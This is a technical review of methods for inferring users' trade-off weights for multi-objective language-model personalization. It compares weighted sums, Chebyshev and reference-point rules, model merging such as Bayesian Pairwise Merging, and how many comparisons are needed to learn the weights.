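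| Setting | Best by weighted sum | Best by Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | w above 0.667 | v above 0.727 |
| B | w from 0.429 to 0.667 | v from 0.435 to 0.727 |
| D | never | v from 0.271 to 0.435 |
| C | w below 0.429 | v below 0.271 |

The rule can rate a worse outcome equal to a better one. A setting with D's thoroughness and a brevity of only 0.70 would tie with D at v = 0.4, because thoroughness has the larger weighted shortfall in both. Adding a very small multiple of the weighted sum breaks such ties.

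Like the weights in the Chebyshev utility, these weights can't be used as trade-off weights. A user whose utility is a weighted sum with w = 0.4 should get C, but a system that used 0.4 as the Chebyshev weight would select D. The system therefore has to use the same rule to interpret the user's answers and to pick the output.

Constraints suit the threshold user better. "Maximize thoroughness, with brevity at least 0.7" selects D, and De Weer and colleagues note that suitable limits can select any point on the front. But the user has to know what is attainable. No setting has a brevity of 0.95, so a request for that has no solution. With a limit of 0.1, the system returns A, just as it would with no limit.

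A reference-point method still returns an attainable outcome when the user asks for an impossible one. In the Pascoletti-Serafini method, the user supplies a target and a direction, and the program finds the outcome that gets furthest past the target in that direction or, if none reaches it, falls least short. Suppose someone asks for 0.6 on thoroughness and 0.8 on brevity, with shortfalls on the two counting equally. No setting achieves this, so the program compares each outcome's larger shortfall, which is 0.12 for D, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.6 for A, and returns D. Wang and colleagues' objection to unattainable targets applies to systems that give the target straight to the language model, not to a program that compares outcomes it knows to be attainable.

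Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, turn the user's weights into a direction. They start from the best score on every dimension and draw a ray towards the compromise point

W = r_min + ω × (r_max − r_min),

where r_min and r_max are the worst and best scores on each dimension, ω holds the weights, and the multiplication is separate for each dimension. In the four-setting example, the scores run from 0.3 to 0.9 on thoroughness and from 0.2 to 0.9 on brevity. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give W = (0.45, 0.725), and the ray from (0.9, 0.9) through W passes almost exactly through D. B and C are both about 0.2 away from it. The user still supplies only weights, but they now describe the proportions in which the user will accept falling short of the best scores.

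A designer can also keep the weighted sum and change the reward dimensions. Emmerich and Deutz describe value functions, which convert each raw score into a degree of satisfaction before summing. In the example, we could add a dimension that equals 1 if an answer's brevity is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.5 on thoroughness and 0.5 on this new dimension, D scores 0.74, C 0.65, A 0.45 and B 0.35, so D is now a supported point. The coin toss between B and C scores only 0.52 because just 55% of its answers pass, so this version also works when the threshold applies to every answer.

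Whether a point is supported depends on which dimensions the developer chose to score. Someone has to know the threshold in advance, although one can be learned from the user's choices by fitting a utility function with a Gaussian process. The user then has to answer more questions.

### How unevenly weights cover a front

Even if every point is supported, some points may be best only for a very narrow range of weights. Frommann tested this on two artificial fronts, one bulging towards the ideal point and one sagging away from it, each with two objectives to minimize. For each method, he tried 99 evenly spaced values of its main parameter and recorded which of 10,001 points on the front came out best.

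On the sagging front, the weighted sum selected only the two ends. His formula puts the switch between them at w = 0.5, so if a user's estimated weight moved from 0.49 to 0.51, the selected point would jump from one end to the other.

On the bulging front, the weighted sum could reach every point, but its selections still piled up at the ends. The formula for this front is

c₂ = (4/3) × [1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4],

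where c₁ and c₂ are the two costs. Its slope runs from −8/3 at one end to −1/3 at the other. A weighted sum picks a point between the ends only if w/(1 − w) lies between 1/3 and 8/3, which means w between 0.25 and 0.727. By our count, 52 of the 99 weights therefore select one of the two extremes.

On this front, a uniform prior over weights, such as the one AMPLe uses, puts more than half its probability on users who want an extreme point. A designer who expects most users to want something in between should instead spread the prior evenly over outcomes.

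The alternatives also had biases. Adding a small weighted sum to a Chebyshev rule produced selections that covered almost the whole sagging front and were only mildly concentrated. Multiplying satisfaction scores kept the selections away from the ends, because a score of zero on either criterion makes the product zero. Frommann also tried fuzzy logic, in which the user names a reference compromise and writes if-then rules. Under one rule, an outcome near the reference on both criteria was "tolerable", and every selection on the sagging front fell at the same end. When he changed "tolerable" to "desirable", the selections spread almost evenly over the front, which few users could predict from the wording of the rule.

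### Rankings by real people

Jovine and colleagues offer some evidence on how often people want points that are hard to reach with weights, which artificial fronts can't provide. They studied choices among flights, headphones and exam schedules. For each task, one experienced person ranked between 11 and 16 favourite items. The researchers then drew 10,000 random weight vectors, with every weight between −1 and 1. They measured the concordance, which is the share of vectors for which the item with the highest weighted sum was on that person's list.

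| Task | Items | Items on the list | Concordance | Chance that a random item is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 33.6% | 5.6% |

On three of the four tasks, random weights did worse than picking an item blindly. Many of the random weights had the wrong sign and rewarded things like high prices. The exam prompt lists eleven measures on which lower is better, and eleven random weights all have the right sign only once in 2,048 draws on average. The poor results therefore don't show that weighted sums can't represent these people's preferences.

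Concordance also measures the share of weight vectors that select a schedule on the expert's list, so a low value doesn't mean that none do. Even 0.15% of 10,000 draws is about 15 weight vectors that selected one of the expert's schedules. On a finite list of schedules, steeply falling weights can reproduce the exam expert's strict order of measures. If each measure moves in steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each weight has to be more than 100 times the sum of all the weights below it. A random draw is unlikely to produce such weights, and so is a language model asked for sensible-looking numbers.

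The measure was still useful for predicting where weights worked. LISTEN-U, which has a language model propose weights, significantly outperformed the other methods where concordance was high but could fall behind where it was low. When the researchers replaced the headphone shopper's strict requirements, such as at least 30 hours of battery life, with softer preferences, concordance rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and LISTEN-U's selections improved. LISTEN-T, which uses no weights, did about equally well on both versions. But the two descriptions differ in other ways too. In the strict one, the shopper prefers the cheaper of two equally good models, while in the soft one, price doesn't matter, so the missing requirements may not explain the whole change.

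With only one expert per task, we can't estimate from these numbers how common strict requirements are among users in general. But if a person states a hard limit, a program could easily improve its choice by discarding the items that break it and applying the weights to the rest.

### The shape of language-model fronts

Gu and colleagues scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 prompts with responses for training an assistant. The front of the original data bulged outward. They then built a subset with a dent in its front and selected training examples from it for a range of weights. They got no examples from the dent when they selected by weighted sum, but did when they used their own method, preference directions.

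The original data therefore show no sign that dents are a serious problem for these two rewards. But these fronts are made up of individual responses, while a trained assistant's front is made up of averages over many prompts, so the two can have different shapes. An assistant that can treat each prompt separately could answer 45% of prompts in the style of B and the rest in the style of C, which has the same effect on its averages as tossing a weighted coin for each prompt. Its measured front could look smooth even if the front for almost every prompt had a dent. For a user with a threshold, a developer should therefore examine the outcomes available for single prompts as well as the averages.

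Preference directions also gave a wider range of trained models on the original data, where there was no dent to explain the difference. Gu and colleagues point out that different weights often selected many of the same training examples, so the models behaved alike. Frommann found the same uneven coverage on his bulging front.

The ParetoHqD paper also claims that training on weighted sums causes models to break down, either by repeating phrases or by answering in fewer than five words. Four of the five methods compared with ParetoHqD did this in 31% to 50% of responses, and ParetoHqD did it in 7%. A control experiment in the paper undermines this explanation. With only the first stage of training, selecting a similarly small set of top examples by weighted sum gave a rate of 6.7%, compared with 6.1% for selecting by preference direction. Training on a small, high-scoring set therefore accounts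 for nearly all of the improvement.

ParetoHqD also fine-tunes a separate model for each set of weights. The experiments used eleven sets, so a new user would have to use the nearest of those eleven models or wait for another training run, which takes about half an hour of GPU time.

### Correct weights and the wrong merged model

Even if a user's values are a weighted sum, their favourite point is supported, and the system knows their weights exactly, it can miss that point when a developer uses the weights as merge coefficients. Shen and colleagues use the weights this way, and they separately assume that, among all the merged models, the one whose coefficients equal the user's true weights gives the user the highest expected weighted sum. Their method runs without this assumption, but they need it to conclude that, with enough answers, the result approaches the best merged model.

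A model with a single parameter θ shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that

thoroughness = 1 − 0.25(1 − θ)² and brevity = 1 − θ².

The model trained for thoroughness has θ = 1 and the one trained for brevity has θ = 0, so merging them with coefficient λ on the thoroughness model gives θ = λ. A user who weights thoroughness and brevity equally values the merged models as follows.

| λ | Thoroughness | Brevity | Value to the user |
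|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (brevity model alone) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 (the user's true weight) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.844 |
| 1 (thoroughness model alone) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

The best coefficient is 0.2, and using the true weight of 0.5 is worse than not merging at all. This is because brevity falls off four times as steeply as thoroughness when θ moves away from the best value for each. If both fell off equally steeply, the best coefficient would equal the weight for every user, but there is no reason to expect equal steepness in a real model with billions of parameters.

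The way a developer averages models can add another error. Shen and colleagues train each model as an adapter that adds the product of two smaller matrices, B × A, to a matrix of the original model. In most of their experiments, they average the Bs and the As separately and then multiply, which isn't the same as averaging the products. If one adapter has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1, each adds 1 to the original model. But the average B and the average A are both 0, so the merged adapter adds 0 instead of 1.

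Their results also show that the best estimate of the weights need not give the best coefficients. They use the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected squared error in the weights if the model and prior are right. Maximum-likelihood estimates varied more from one set of answers to another with up to 100 comparisons, but simulated users still preferred the models merged with them. After 100 comparisons, the posterior-mean models won 28% of decided contests against the maximum-likelihood models for radiology summaries, 45% for image captions and 43% for stories. A likely reason is that the prior pulls the coefficients towards an equal merge, which is not very distinctive when it combines 29 models. With 500 comparisons, when the prior matters less, the posterior-mean models' win rate for summaries rose to 44%.

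Estimated weights can still be useful without merging. In one test, Shen and colleagues inferred weights for two simulated doctors and used each doctor's weights to define the reward for training a new summarization model. Each doctor preferred the model trained with their own weights to those trained with equal weights or the other doctor's weights. This avoids the mismatch but requires a training run for each user.

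It takes less computation to keep the user's weights separate from the system's coefficients. The developer merges the models at a grid of coefficients, measures each merged model's outcome vector once, and then gives each user the model whose outcomes they value most. A grid in steps of 0.1 requires 11 measurements for two models and 286 for four. The 29 radiology models would require about 470 million, so the developer would have to search that grid selectively.

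This lookup also works for users whose values are not a weighted sum, because a program can rank the measured outcomes by a threshold as easily as by weights. It may also find a point like D. The theorem about unsupported points applies to systems that maximize a weighted sum, which averaging parameters doesn't do, so some merged models may land in a dent in the front, where no weighted sum would select them.

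## Whether choices, descriptions or direct training serve a user better

A developer can infer a user's weights from choices or from a description, or can skip weights and fine-tune a model on the choices. Studies that run several of these methods on the same task give the most direct evidence of which works best.

### Robots in simulated houses

In 2023, Hwang and colleagues trained a single robot policy that takes weights as input, then compared four ways of finding the weights. The robot had up to 500 steps to find an object in a simulated house. Its reward had five dimensions: saving time, taking a direct path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and safety. People gave feedback for five scenarios that the researchers wrote, including an urgent search, a robot with a low battery and a quiet search at midnight.

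In the first method, a person steers the robot through one search, and a program looks for the weights under which the trained policy would most likely have taken the same steps. In the second, the person compares pairs of runs, and in the third, two groups of runs. In the fourth, ChatGPT translates an instruction into weights.

| Method | Answers | Runs watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate with people |
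|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 1 | none | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Instruction, with reasoning | 1 | none | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The similarity is again the cosine with the experts' weights, since nobody knows a user's true weights. For the win rates, Hwang and colleagues showed five participants two runs, one made for the given scenario and one made for a different scenario, and asked which they preferred for the given scenario. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

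Among the five methods that people judged, the instruction came fourth on similarity but second on win rate, so agreement with the experts' numbers did not reliably predict which runs people preferred. Hwang and colleagues report that groups of two beat single pairs by 17.8%, but this is a relative gain, equal to 9.8 percentage points. With five participants, even that difference is weak evidence, and the smaller gaps in the last column provide very little evidence.

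### Why groups did better than single pairs

For a group comparison, the system chooses two separate regions of the weight space, such as one with high weights on safety and one with low. It draws several weight vectors from each region, runs the robot with them, and shows the person both groups of runs. It then rules out the region whose group the person did not choose. After the last question, it searches the remaining weights for those that make the person's answers most likely.

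A single run is noisy evidence of the weights behind it. A cautious robot may bump into a chair in one house, and a careless one may get through another without hitting anything. If comparing one pair of runs identifies the region containing the user's weights 70% of the time, taking the majority result from five independent pairs identifies it 84% of the time.

But this user has watched ten runs to give one answer. Judging the five pairs separately could have supplied up to 0.59 bits of information, compared with 0.36 bits from the single answer about the group. Taking a majority takes fewer clicks but loses some of the information in what the person saw, so it can't explain why groups did so much better than single pairs when people watched 100 runs in both cases.

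The way the weights were fitted probably explains part of the difference. Hwang and colleagues also report how concentrated each set of weights is, and every estimate from single pairs scores 0.800. With five objectives, the ordinary Gini coefficient is 0.800 when one weight is 1 and the others are 0. If an expert chose 0.6 for one objective and 0.1 for each of the others, an estimate with all its weight on that objective would have a similarity of 0.95, and one with all its weight on any other would have 0.16. An average of 0.358 would then mean that the fit picked the right objective about a quarter of the time, barely more than the one in five expected by chance.

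Fixing the choice noise in advance can cause such extreme estimates, as Oh and colleagues showed with a counterexample for the ordinary Bayesian update. Hwang and colleagues fixed τ at 1 for single pairs, which could have made the estimates extreme if the reward differences were small on that scale. The group method used a different fitting procedure, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the question rather than the fit.

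Hwang and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. In their example, a group wins only if the user prefers its run in at least two thirds of the pairs, and five runs per group keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%. In the worst case their construction allows, the user prefers the right group's run in each pair 67% of the time. The wrong group then wins at least four of the five pairs about 4% of the time, and the right group only 46%. Neither group wins in the remaining half of cases, which are not errors under the bound.

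*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback* also studies the idea theoretically. Users compare two small weighted sets of representative trajectories, and an algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy from a small number of these comparisons.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues introduced Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which infers the choice noise along with the weights. They tested it against a much wider set of competing methods.

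Each task has its own library of single-reward models, which all its users share. The library for radiology summaries covers 29 rewards, including word overlap with a reference summary and several measures of clinical accuracy. The one for short stories covers 16, including length, surprise and dialogue quality, and the one for image captions covers 21.

BPM's prior over the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. BPM uses the same parameter, s, for every reward. With s = 1, all weight vectors are equally probable. A smaller s makes it more likely that a few rewards have most of the weight, although the average weight is the same for each reward. Shen and colleagues set s to about 0.2 for summaries, 0.25 for captions and 0.99 for stories, based on how the rewards in each library vary together.

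The logarithm of the temperature τ has a normal prior with mean log 2 and standard deviation 1, so τ has a 95% prior probability of lying between about 0.3 and 14. Fixing τ would seriously restrict the model. With τ = 1, for example, BPM could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence, because the rescaled score differences never exceed 1.

The posterior mean of the weights supplies the merge coefficients, so a user who has made no choices gets an equal merge of the whole library.

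The simulated users were language models given written descriptions, with six users each for summaries and captions and seven for stories. One played an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible. Another played a librarian choosing stories to read to young children. Each user judged every pair of outputs twice, once in each order, and BPM received only the choices that matched. The same model with the same description later judged the finished systems on new inputs.

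### The contests

The table shows how often BPM won, in percent, when each user had supplied 100 comparisons. The main figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the outputs. The figures in brackets count each of these as half a win.

| Opponent | Information about the user | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | None | 91.7 (76.5) | 77.1 (71.9) | 64.3 (58.6) |
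| Original model | None | 76.8 (69.3) | 74.6 (71.8) | 71.3 (62.7) |
| Weights translated from the description | Description | 59.6 (63.1) | 72.0 (67.2) | 58.9 (55.0) |
| Best of eight drafts | Same choices | 82.5 (70.0) | 67.6 (64.6) | 56.8 (54.0) |
| Written principles in the prompt | Same choices | 74.4 (65.0) | 48.2 (47.6) | 44.0 (45.5) |
| Maximum-likelihood merge | Same choices | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
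| Adapted Spectral Souping | Same choices | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning for each user (DPO) | Same choices | 37.9 (42.4) | 7.9 (16.4) | 36.1 (41.6) |

BPM clearly beat the equal merge on all three tasks, so the choices supplied useful coefficients. But the 91.7% win rate excludes undecided contests, so a user would notice an improvement less often than that. If a system wins 50 of 100 contests, loses 10 and leaves 40 undecided, its decided win rate is 83%, but only 70% if undecided contests count as half a win. On summaries, the equal merge was also easier to beat than the original model, which had no reward training.

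Longer or simpler text doesn't explain all of the personalization. For stories, Shen and colleagues compared the models fitted to a simulated librarian and a simulated literary magazine editor, using only pairs of stories of similar length. When each model was fitted with 500 comparisons, the librarian preferred the librarian's model in 54 of 55 decided cases, and the editor preferred the editor's model in 44 of 49.

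### Choices against a description

BPM, using choices, had modest win rates of 59.6%, 72.0% and 58.9% against weights translated from descriptions, even though the translator had a large advantage. The translator was given the exact text that defined the simulated user, while BPM was given only choices. A real user would rarely write such a complete account of their taste, so a translator would normally have less to work with.

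In other ways, the test put descriptions at a disadvantage. The translator, gpt-oss-20b, is a fairly small language model, and it had to divide 100 points among all the rewards after reading a one-line definition of each. Someone who knows that an emergency doctor wants a brief summary would still find it hard to decide how many points to give a particular measure of word overlap. The translator never saw an output, so it couldn't correct its weights as LISTEN-U does.

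Comparing stories also takes the user much more effort than describing their taste. If each story has 400 words, 100 comparisons require reading 80,000 words, about the length of a novel. A user could write a paragraph about their taste in a few minutes. BPM's lead over the translator grew when it had 500 comparisons, but these require five times as much reading, while the description takes no extra effort.

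Another problem is that the same language model made the choices and judged the results. BPM could therefore learn that model's tendencies as well as the preferences in the description, which a translator given only the description can't do. These tendencies seem to matter. When Shen and colleagues reworded the descriptions given to the judge, five of six pairs of simulated users still preferred their own models. In the sixth pair, the ward doctor with the reworded description chose the ward doctor's model over the emergency doctor's in only 34.5% of decided cases.

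Learning from a real person's choices would have the advantage of picking up habits that nobody thought to describe. In the simulations, we can't separate this advantage from learning how one language model responds to one wording.

None of the methods compared with BPM puts the user's description directly into the model's prompt, which would be the simplest way to use it. The closest one has gpt-oss-20b infer written principles from the choices and adds them to the prompt of the equal merge. It slightly outperformed BPM on captions and stories but did worse on summaries. Written principles can therefore contain at least as much useful information as BPM's coefficients on some tasks, even when both come from the same choices.

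### Choices against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning used the same choices as BPM and won 62.1%, 92.1% and 63.9% of decided contests. For someone who cares only about output quality, this is the strongest result in favour of direct training.

The missing dimensions may explain why the gap was so large for captions. One simulated user, a magazine editor, wants vivid words and graceful rhythm. The 21 caption rewards mostly measure overlap with plain reference captions and whether the caption names the right objects. One measures reading difficulty, but none measures good prose. Fine-tuning can learn the editor's preference for good prose directly from the editor's choices.

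Adapted Spectral Souping also beat BPM easily on captions, without fine-tuning for individual users. It fits coefficients to the same choices but lets the coefficients be negative, so it can move a model away from a reward as well as towards it. This could help with the magazine editor, who wants captions unlike the plain references. The gap between the two methods remained when Shen and colleagues merged both sets of coefficients in the same way.

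We therefore can't conclude that fine-tuning beats every method that merges shared models just because it beat BPM. Shen and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between fine-tuning and adapted Spectral Souping, and we can't infer which is better from how often each beat BPM. Unlike BPM's coefficients, those from Spectral Souping can't serve as sliders.

The result for summaries also depends on the judge. With 500 comparisons, BPM won 55.4% of decided contests against fine-tuning according to the original judge and 83.3% according to a judge from another model family. For captions, BPM won about 15% according to both judges.

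Fine-tuning needs a separate training run for each user, which here consisted of 40 updates with 32 pairs each, or about 13 passes through the 100 pairs. Fine-tuning may well be the better choice for a hospital with four radiologists, but a service with a million users has a much stronger reason to merge.

### Do the weights describe what the user values?

If BPM's weights described a user's values well, a developer could use them to give the user the finished model with the highest weighted score. Shen and colleagues tried this on summaries, choosing among the single-reward models and various merges. After 100 comparisons, the selected models' win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 percentage points lower than BPM's. Selecting with the inferred weights was only 2.9 points better than selecting with equal weights.

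So the numbers worked well as merge coefficients but poorly as a way of ranking models. One possible reason is that a model trained on a single metric can score very highly on it without writing summaries that people want to read. A developer who uses the lookup method from the previous section should check that users like the selected models, because a high weighted sum doesn't guarantee that they will.

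### The human evidence

In Shen and colleagues' work, one author supplied all the human judgments. The author chose captions while playing the magazine editor, and then while playing someone choosing captions for a children's picture book. BPM fitted a model to each role from about 100 choices, and the author compared captions for new images without knowing which model had written each one.

The picture-book model beat the equal merge 44 to 8, with 48 ties, and the magazine model beat it 84 to 7, with 9 ties. In each role, the author strongly preferred the model fitted to that role over the other fitted model, so a person's choices can produce clearly different merged models. But the author knew the hypothesis and was following instructions, so we learn little about how well BPM captures a person's own taste. The human test also didn't include translated descriptions or fine-tuning, so the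 comparisons with those methods rest entirely on simulated users.

### Starting from a description and correcting it with choices

A system can use both words and choices by translating the user's description into a prior and treating the choices as data. In BPM, this would mean replacing the equal entries of the Dirichlet prior with c × m, where m is the translated weight vector and a larger c places more trust in m.

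Suppose a user of the four-setting assistant has w = 0.6 and should get B. They ask for answers that are "mostly thorough", which a language model translates as weights of 0.7 on thoroughness and 0.3 on brevity. These weights alone would select A. With c = 10, the prior has parameters 7 and 3. The user then picks B over A, and we model this choice using Bradley–Terry with τ = 0.1.

| Information | Estimate of w | Selected setting |
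|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0.70 | A |
| One choice alone, uniform prior | 0.37 | C |
| Description and choice | 0.64 | B |

The two sources give the right setting only when combined. But a user with w = 0.6 picks A over B about 40% of the time, and in that case the combined estimate rises to 0.75 and the system stays with A.

A misleading start takes several answers to correct, as with a prior taken from earlier users. Here, a user who really wants C has to pick it over B four times in a row before the estimate selects it. A designer can set c by checking how far translations for earlier users were from the weights that fitted their later choices. The translated weights also need a small amount added to every entry, because later answers can't raise a weight that a Dirichlet prior sets to exactly zero, and a translator with 100 points to share among 29 rewards may well leave some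 at zero.

GUIDE, the system for investment advice, already updates one distribution from both statements and choices, although only with simulated investors. Shen and colleagues tested descriptions and choices separately, but they had both for the same simulated users, so their data could be used to test the combination directly. They could compare a prior based on the user's own description with one based on another user's, to check that any gain comes from what the user wrote.

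A test with real people should also include fine-tuning and a plain prompt containing the description. The fairest test would give every method the same amount of a participant's time, since making a hundred comparisons and writing one paragraph take very different amounts of work. Participants should then judge new outputs without knowing which method produced them.

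## How many answers it takes to learn the weights

Whether ten answers are enough, or even a hundred, depends first on which pairs the user compares.

### What a set of pairs can teach

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user's choices depend on b = w/τ, their trade-off weights divided by their choice noise. The Fisher information measures how much a set of answers can teach about b:

F = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Δrᵢ Δrᵢᵀ.

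Here Δrᵢ is the difference between the two outcome vectors in comparison i, and pᵢ is the probability that the user picks the first option. PReF uses the same total, plus a penalty term, to choose its questions. If the information about one dimension is separate from the information about the others, the standard error of that dimension's coefficient is roughly 1 divided by the square root of its diagonal entry in F.

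Suppose a user cares about brevity and humour, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and τ = 0.2, so b = (3, 2). They answer 100 questions, each comparing two answers that differ by 0.5 in brevity and by only 0.02 in humour. The shorter answer is the funnier one half the time. The user picks the shorter answer about 82% of the time, so p(1 − p) is about 0.15. The information is 100 × 0.15 × 0.5², or about 3.7, on brevity, and 100 × 0.15 × 0.02², or 0.006, on humour. The standard errors on the brevity and humour entries of b are therefore about 0.5 and 13, so we still can't tell whether the user likes or dislikes humour. Ten more pairs that differed by 0.5 in humour alone would reduce the standard error on humour from 13 to 1.4.

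Shen and colleagues prove that each comparison gives direct evidence about at most one direction in the space of weights, and that in directions no comparison covers, the posterior depends only on the prior. Because 29 weights that sum to one can vary in 28 independent directions, ten comparisons leave at least 18 directions without direct evidence. Further comparisons may not cover the rest, because the radiology rewards include four versions of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and a summary that does well on one version will usually do well on the others.

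### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose the user never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining weights in half. We want to narrow the region of possible weights to a fraction ε of its original width in each of its d − 1 directions, so its volume has to fall to ε^(d−1). After n answers the volume is 2^(−n) of the original, which gives

n = (d − 1) log₂(1/ε).

With ε = 0.1, each direction takes about 3.3 answers, for a total of about 13 answers for five dimensions and 93 for 29. No choice of two-way questions can guarantee a smaller volume after the same number of answers, because one of the two possible answers always leaves at least half the volume. A real pool of questions may require more answers, since it may contain no question that splits the remaining weights evenly.

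A tenth of the original width is a strict standard for 29 weights. If we only wanted each weight to the nearest 0.1, there would be about 470 million possible vectors, and 29 answers that each halved the remaining candidates could identify the right one. But 29 weights average 0.034, so most would round to zero.

### What noise does to the count

Precision improves much more slowly when the answers are noisy. Fisher information adds across answers, so n similar answers give n times the information of one, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

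If a user of the four-setting assistant has w = 0.6 on thoroughness and a known τ of 0.1, we can calculate how much they reveal by comparing answers that score like A and C. A's advantage over C changes by 1.3 as w goes from 0 to 1, so each choice gives 0.69 × 0.31 × (1.3/0.1)², or about 36, units of information about w. The standard error is 0.053 after ten answers and 0.026 after 40. If the user never erred, ten answers that each halved the range of possible weights would narrow it to a width of about 0.001, but this noisy user would need about 28,000 answers to reach a standard error of 0.001.

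Better questions greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Comparing C with D gives only 2.8 units per answer, so it takes 13 times as many answers to reach the same precision. But under the Bradley–Terry model, uncertainty in the weights shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of answers, whichever questions the system asks, because a user's error rate approaches 50% as the options get closer in value. If a user made mistakes at the same rate on close and easy questions, the system could keep asking about close options and narrow the weights exponentially fast.

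### AMPLe's learning curves

Oh and colleagues ran AMPLe on simulated users with three reward dimensions and compared its questions with random ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the estimated and true weights predict different choices. All rows use AMPLe's two-valued update.

| Task | User's errors | Questions | After 10 answers | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
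| Assistant | none | random | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Assistant | none | active | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Assistant | about 10% | random | 11.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Assistant | about 10% | active | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Summaries | none | random | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Summaries | none | active | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summaries | about 23% | random | 21.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Summaries | about 23% | active | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

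With error-free users, 10 actively chosen questions about summaries did slightly better than 100 random ones. The reduction in questions was smaller with noisy users. Twenty active questions still beat 100 random ones on summaries, but not on the assistant task.

The noisy rows also fit the square-root rule fairly well. Ten times as many answers should reduce the error by a factor of about 3.2, and AMPLe's error fell by a factor of 2.9 on one task and 3.1 on the other. When users answered without error on the assistant task, doubling the answers from 10 to 20 reduced AMPLe's error by a factor of nine.

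Active selection can also do worse than random questions if the update doesn't fit how the user answers. When Oh and colleagues combined active selection with the ordinary Bayesian update, the estimate for the noisy summary user mispredicted 25.7% of pairs after 20 answers, compared with 13.2% for random questions. Active selection was more accurate by 100 answers, but few users would answer that many questions.

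With four dimensions, AMPLe took about 20 answers to converge for a user who made no errors and about 40 for one who answered roughly 10% of questions wrongly. The halving formula gives ten answers for ε = 0.1. All methods learned more slowly when each question concerned a new request, as is usual in a conversation.

### Skipping questions that earlier answers have settled

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, use weights only to choose the questions. Their method, MPG-DPO, trains the assistant directly on the answers and never reports a user's weights. Each round has five steps:

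1. The assistant writes several responses to a prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. A program predicts each response's scores on dimensions such as correctness and clarity, with a margin of error.
3. It drops any response that another response beats, beyond the margin of error, under every weight vector consistent with the earlier answers.
4. From the rest, it picks the pair on which the consistent weights disagree most strongly.
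5. The user chooses, and the system updates both the set of consistent weights and the assistant.

The weights consistent with a user's answers form a cone, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking. The program only has to check the cone's edges, because a response that ranks first at every edge also ranks first everywhere in between.

Suppose a user of the four-setting assistant has picked B over A and B over C. If we trust both answers, w lies between 0.429 and 0.667. We don't need to ask about a pair in which the first response is 0.2 more thorough and 0.1 less brief, because that response wins across the whole range, by 0.03 at w = 0.429 and by 0.10 at w = 0.667. If the first response is instead 0.3 more thorough and 0.3 less brief, the question is worth asking, because that response wins by 0.10 at w = 0.667 but loses by 0.04 at w = 0.429.

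AMPLe would skip the first question too, because it would predict one answer as much more likely than the other. MPG-DPO goes further by dropping a response that some third response beats. This makes sense when the comparison will be used to train the assistant, which would learn little from comparing two poor responses. For learning weights, however, two poor responses can be as informative as two good ones.

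MPG-DPO's protection against mistaken answers is weak. It discards an answer only if every consistent weight vector contradicts it by more than a threshold. A user with w = 0.6 slightly prefers the more thorough response in the second pair. If they click on the other one by accident, the method rules out every w above 0.5, including the true value, and later answers can't restore it.

Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound that limits the number of wasted questions, which are those that include a response beaten under every consistent weight vector. With high probability, at most a constant times (log T)² of the first T questions are wasted, so the wasted share goes to zero as T grows. The proof assumes that each beaten response trails some alternative by at least a fixed margin at every edge of the cone. It also takes the learned cone as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the cone contains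 the user's true weights or bound how many answers it takes to find them. The constants are also large. With 100 text features, a margin of 0.1, error-free scores and the remaining constants set to 1, the bound is higher than T until T reaches about 1.2 million.

The measured gains from MPG-DPO are modest. When all methods started with the same data and asked the same number of questions, a model trained with MPG-DPO won 60.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 59.2% for a version that fitted trade-off weights and chose questions by information gain. With a second base model, the figures were 58.3% and 57.1%. Replacing the learned cone with a fixed rule that drops only dominated responses also gave 59.2%, so learning the user's trade-offs seems to add about 1.5 points.

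A language model stood in for the user throughout. With three different models in that role, MPG-DPO beat training on ordinary sampled pairs by 1.4, 0.6 and 1.5 points. These experiments compare methods at one fixed budget, so they don't show how many answers a person would have to give.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging from 10 to 500 comparisons

Shen and colleagues varied the number of comparisons. On all three of their tasks, BPM's merged models beat the equal merge after only ten. Between 100 and 500 comparisons, the win rate against the equal merge rose by 12 points to 76.1% for stories, hardly changed for captions and fell by 3 points to 88.4% for summaries.

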